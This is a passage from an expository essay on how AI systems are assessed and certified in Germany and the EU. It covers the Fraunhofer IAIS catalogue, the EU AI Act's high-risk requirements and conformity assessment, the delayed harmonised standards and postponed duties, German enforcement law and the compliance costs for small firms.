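The catalogue's method starts from one specific use, so it is harder to apply to foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) extended the catalogue's approach to these models in *Vertrauenswürdige KI-Anwendungen mit Foundation-Modellen entwickeln*. Wrobel was not one of the nine authors.

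A carmaker can describe the conditions in which its pedestrian detector has to work and systematically search them for the detector's weaknesses. Mock and colleagues consider such a description practically impossible for a foundation model. Benchmarks, which compare models on standard types of task, therefore replace targeted tests. Like Baeva and colleagues, the team concludes that assessors still have to examine each application built on such a model.

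Their six-step procedure runs from defining the application's purpose, through choosing a foundation model, to monitoring the application in use. They add risks that matter more with these models, such as invented explanations and a confident tone that leads users to trust wrong answers. They leave open whether the foundation model itself is sound. They argue that its providers have so much market power that only regulation or commercial pressure could bring an answer.

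In February 2025, Fraunhofer IAIS announced an assessment department that turned this work into a permanent service. Wrobel said that the institute could now better cover "the entire range of assurance, from classical systems to generative AI". The department also develops test criteria and software that automates assessments, and its intended clients include the testing and certification industry.

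Fink and colleagues, again without Wrobel, moved the catalogue's questions into daily development. Their case study is BITMARCK, which supplies software to German statutory health insurers. At the start of each project phase, its developers fill in *decision records*, in which they state a risk, their decision and the reasons for it. One data scientist found the first round an enormous amount of work, partly because many of the questions were new to the team, but the next round was easier.

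Sermad Abbas, the co-author from BITMARCK, warns that teams who leave the records until the end of a phase may use them only to justify what they have already done. In an assessment, the developer of the hiring tool could likewise measure the 9-point gap first, then choose a 10-point limit and write a convincing reason for it. An assessor who sees only the finished documents would have trouble noticing this, although dated records would help.

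None of this later work provides a method for assessing agents, applications in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Mock and colleagues explain that the model writes a command, such as one to send an email, and the surrounding software executes it. They list agents that develop in unexpected ways as a risk to autonomy and control, but none of their six steps is devoted to agents. The announcement of the assessment department does not mention agents, and in the 2026 paper they appear only in a note on one author's research.

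An assessor could still try to apply the catalogue to an agent, but would find it hard to define the limits of the application beforehand because an agent selects its actions while it is running. If the agent also calls on other models, the assessor would again have to deal with the interaction between AI components, which the catalogue leaves out.

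## Standards and the EU AI Act: from voluntary certificates to legal duties

The catalogue leaves open who should set common limits for each kind of use. In Germany, planning for this fell to the standards organisation DIN and its electrotechnical counterpart, DKE. As part of the federal government's AI strategy, they published a standardisation roadmap for AI in 2020 and a second edition in 2022. The roadmap is a plan for which standards to write or revise. According to the slides of Wrobel's 2022 keynote, it involved 570 experts and contains 123 recommendations on 341 pages.

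According to the slides, the certification chapter calls for a testing framework that makes assessments comparable and for criteria that turn demands such as fairness into something an assessor can check. The catalogue helps mainly with the criteria. Assessments would be comparable only if every assessor applied the same numerical threshold for a given use, like the roadmap's minimum scores for translation software.

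Fraunhofer IAIS had a seat on the roadmap's steering group and headed its working group on certification. Maximilian Poretschkin led the working group. The slides list both roles as the institute's, without naming Wrobel or anyone else for either.

The institute also helped DIN examine more than 30,000 standards in a project from January 2022 to December 2023. Many standards predate machine learning. A standard might be based on the assumption, for example, that a machine always responds to the same input in the same way, which is not true of a model that keeps learning. Fraunhofer IAIS refined the definitions of "AI relevance" and "AI suitability" and developed a prototype AI tool to help sort the standards.

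### Wrobel's case for the Act

When Wrobel gave the keynote on 13 December 2022, the European Parliament and the member states' governments were still negotiating the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. According to his slides, the law's goal was to regulate AI in line with European values, "enable and enforce" its development and ensure trust in it. Legal compliance was the last of the three business reasons he gave for trustworthy AI. He told companies to expect strong requirements for high-risk systems and gave the selection of job candidates as an example.

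The 2019 white paper proposed to build trust through voluntary certification. A law also covers careless suppliers, who would never volunteer for an inspection. How much trust the law earns depends on who checks compliance, and the slides list a conformity assessment for high-risk systems but do not specify who would carry it out. Wrobel gave the keynote some nineteen months before the final text appeared, so it cannot be read as his judgement of the rules that companies now face.

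### Which systems are high-risk

The Act, published in July 2024, bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence the decision.

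The product route depends on older safety laws. AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and if the law on that product already requires an outside body to assess it. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) object that adding AI can make a product riskier, yet the AI does not count as high-risk if the product did not already require outside assessment. One of their examples is custom-made medical software, which can escape outside assessment even if a wrong answer could kill the patient. All four writers work for the German Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of testing organisations, but they write in their own names.

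### What Articles 9 to 15 require

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must meet the requirements in seven articles. Article 9 requires a risk management process that covers the system's whole life. Article 10 sets quality criteria for the training and test data, which the provider must also examine for bias. Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that allow users to interpret the results. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee and stop the system, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

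Most of this would be familiar to someone who had worked through the catalogue. The Act also shares the catalogue's main limitation, which is that it uses the word "appropriate" instead of setting numerical thresholds. The articles do not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be or how far its acceptance rates may differ between groups.

However, Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand. A company is therefore not allowed to measure the gap between two groups and then set the limit to match, though it could still choose a generous limit at the start.

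### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 determines who checks that a system meets these requirements. This partly depends on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited such a standard, those who follow it are presumed to comply. The table combines the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the amendments of July 2026.

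| High-risk system | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote face identification | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Other uses in Annex III | CV sorting | The provider |
| Products in Section A of Annex I | Medical devices, lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires |
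| Products in Section B of Annex I | Vehicles, machinery | The AI Act sets no procedure; the laws on these products are to take over its requirements |

Annex VI of the Act sets out three steps for the self-assessment. The provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It then compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and finally confirms that its development process and its plans for monitoring match the documentation. No outsider has to read any of this before the product goes on sale, although the authorities can ask for it later.

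The white paper proposed that accredited inspectors examine AI applications, and a hiring tool would have been an obvious candidate. Under the Act, the maker of that tool assesses it without outside inspection. The Act turned many of the white paper's concerns into legal requirements for high-risk systems, but it does not require independent inspection for most of the uses in Annex III. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

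Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have also criticised outside assessment for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. The Act addresses this with rules on independence. Under Article 31, a notified body may not help to design or market high-risk systems, or offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. Fraunhofer IAIS develops AI applications and helps companies to comply with the Act, so it would probably have to give up or separate off much of its work to qualify as a notified body. It is better placed to supply assessment methods. The services listed in its *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* include test requirements for particular fields and the computing infrastructure for AI test laboratories.

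Jacobs and colleagues also found that many of the procedures in product law include no audit of the company's quality management, which is central to the AI Act's own procedures. An inspector might approve a sample of a product without asking how its maker would detect that its model was getting worse. The amendments, published a week after the article, partly close this gap, since an assessment under the laws in Section A must now also cover the quality management system.

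A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If it continues to learn in use, changes that the provider described in the original documentation do not count as substantial modifications. A company could therefore retrain its hiring tool every month without a new assessment, provided it had documented in advance what would change and how the tool would perform. The white paper had called the controlled use of such systems an unsolved problem. The Act leaves the technical side open but requires the provider to commit to limits on the learning.

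### How much of the paperwork the catalogue covers

Poretschkin and colleagues wrote the catalogue when the Act was still a draft, so a developer who relies on it has to check its documents against the final law. Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain, and much of it has a counterpart in the catalogue:

- The AI profile describes the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, as the general description in Annex IV must.
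- The records on data, the AI component and the embedding correspond to the detailed account of how the provider designed, trained and tested the system.
- The risk analysis provides material for the description of risk management.
- The measures for operation provide material for the plan to monitor the system after its release.

The final law also requires providers to explain why their performance metrics suit the system. The 2021 draft had no separate item for this, but the catalogue already called for developers to justify each metric.

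The catalogue omits some items, such as the list of harmonised standards applied and the EU declaration of conformity, because they belong to the legal procedure. Article 17 requires a quality management system for the whole company, whereas the catalogue deals with a single application.

An assessor who uses the catalogue can skip a dimension after rating its protection requirement low, whereas the provider of a high-risk system must comply with Article 10 of the AI Act even if it considers bias unlikely. A finished safeguarding argument would therefore not establish compliance, though it would be a good first draft of the technical documentation.

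### Late standards and postponed duties

Providers need harmonised standards to know what "appropriate" means in practice. They may comply with the Act without following these standards, but they must then show that their own solution is good enough.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that they missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies it as EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management. The others were still in development.

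This first standard helps a company organise its work, but it does not provide a test for a model's robustness or fairness. The delay also affects who carries out the assessment. If the high-risk rules applied today, the provider of a face identification system would have to go to a notified body, because there are no harmonised standards for Articles 9 to 15.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The two main reasons the legislators gave were that the standards and the national authorities were late. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will take effect even if the standards miss another deadline.

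A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date may also keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it unchanged in the following years without a conformity assessment.

Outsiders also find it hard to follow how the standards are developed. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The request matters because unelected committees are writing standards that will settle much of what the Act's general wording leaves open.

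### Fraunhofer's position and the German law

Each member state must name the authorities that enforce the Act. In October 2025, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft issued a statement on the German government's draft law. The thirteen listed contributors include Poretschkin and one other member of Fraunhofer IAIS, but not Wrobel.

The organisation welcomed the plan to make the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates energy, telecommunications, post and railways, the central authority for AI. It argued that a single authority would interpret the Act more consistently. It also wanted a permanent advisory board of outside experts from research, business and civil society. This board would take part in standards work and prioritise the needs listed in the roadmap's second edition. In Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Fraunhofer begrüßt geplantes Gesetz zur Durchführung der EU-KI-Verordnung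 in Deutschland* (2025), its president, Holger Hanselka, called for smart regulation instead of bureaucracy.

Two of the proposals would have shifted risk away from companies. One was for Germany to push in Brussels for a period without fines until all the standards and guidelines were available. The other was to let companies ask the authority for a binding ruling, for example on whether their system was high-risk, and to treat the request as approved if the authority missed its deadline. The period without fines is easy to defend, since companies can hardly follow standards that don't exist yet. Automatic approval is riskier, because a harmful system could get through if the authority was short of staff.

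In the statement, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft also cites the Commission and expects questions about metrics, benchmarks and limits for particular products to remain open even when the harmonised standards are complete. If so, the gap that the catalogue left will persist under the Act. The organisation concludes that industry will need research to fill it and that projects such as Zertifizierte KI should continue. This is plausible, but Fraunhofer institutes would be among the first to receive funding for such work.

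The Bundestag debated the bill on 11 June 2026, as announced in Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported its passage the next day. According to Schäfer's *Bundesnetzagentur*, the law took effect on 29 July and gave the agency its central role. It also made the agency responsible for promoting innovation. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, called in *KI-MIG* for the rapid creation of a capable supervisory authority. Its members would gain from more testing. Germany now has a regulator for the Act more than a year before the main high-risk duties begin.

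### A voluntary standard for the remaining systems

The AI Act requires no conformity assessment for systems below the high-risk level, so voluntary certificates have the most scope there. MISSION KI, an initiative funded by the federal digital ministry, targets this market. Fraunhofer IAIS is its scientific partner and has worked with PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, VDE and two specialist AI testing companies on a minimum quality standard for low-risk AI. The standard is meant to be compatible with the Act and usable in any industry, and companies can advertise that they meet it.

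This is close to the 2019 idea of a certificate that rewards good suppliers, but it covers the applications where the least is at stake. A single minimum for all industries would make results easier to compare than the catalogue does. But it would have to suit both a film recommender and a program that sorts invoices, so it could hardly set strict numerical limits for either.

### What the rules cost small firms

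Critics still find the Act too demanding after the postponement. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only give Brussels more time. The European Parliament and Council concede in the Omnibus that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected, but they blame the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. If this explanation is right, much of the burden should ease once the standards arrive, but it will remain if the requirements themselves are excessive, as Raposo argues.

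Small firms have the most to lose either way, since much of the work costs the same however many copies a company sells. Suppose that testing and documenting a hiring tool costs 60,000 euros. A supplier with 1,000 customers has to recover 60 euros from each, while a start-up with ten has to recover 6,000. The original Act let small and medium-sized firms use a simplified form for technical documentation, and the Omnibus extends this to somewhat larger companies. The Omnibus also lets all small and medium-sized firms set up a simpler quality management system, an option previously reserved for the smallest businesses. These changes reduce paperwork, but small firms still have to test their models.

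The argument for clear tests is that they save companies the work of finding out what is enough to comply. A standard gives the start-up a prescribed test to run, so that it and its competitors don't each have to choose a fairness metric, defend the choice and perhaps pay a lawyer to confirm it. The legislators apply this reasoning to AI in regulated products. For these, the Commission must request standards that cover both the AI Act and the product law, so that manufacturers don't have to test and document everything twice.

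Evidence from companies only partly supports this argument. At BITMARCK, documenting decisions became easier after a laborious first round, which suggests that much of the effort goes into learning what to ask. WIK's finding that small firms often have to research seals themselves is consistent with this. Fraunhofer IAIS also reports that it compared risk assessment frameworks for a large international company, which then improved its risk management across regions with different requirements. However, this account comes from the institute that sold the service and contains no figures, and a start-up could hardly commission the same study. A standard also does not supply the AI expertise that many managers in the BCG survey found lacking, and somebody still has to carry out its tests.
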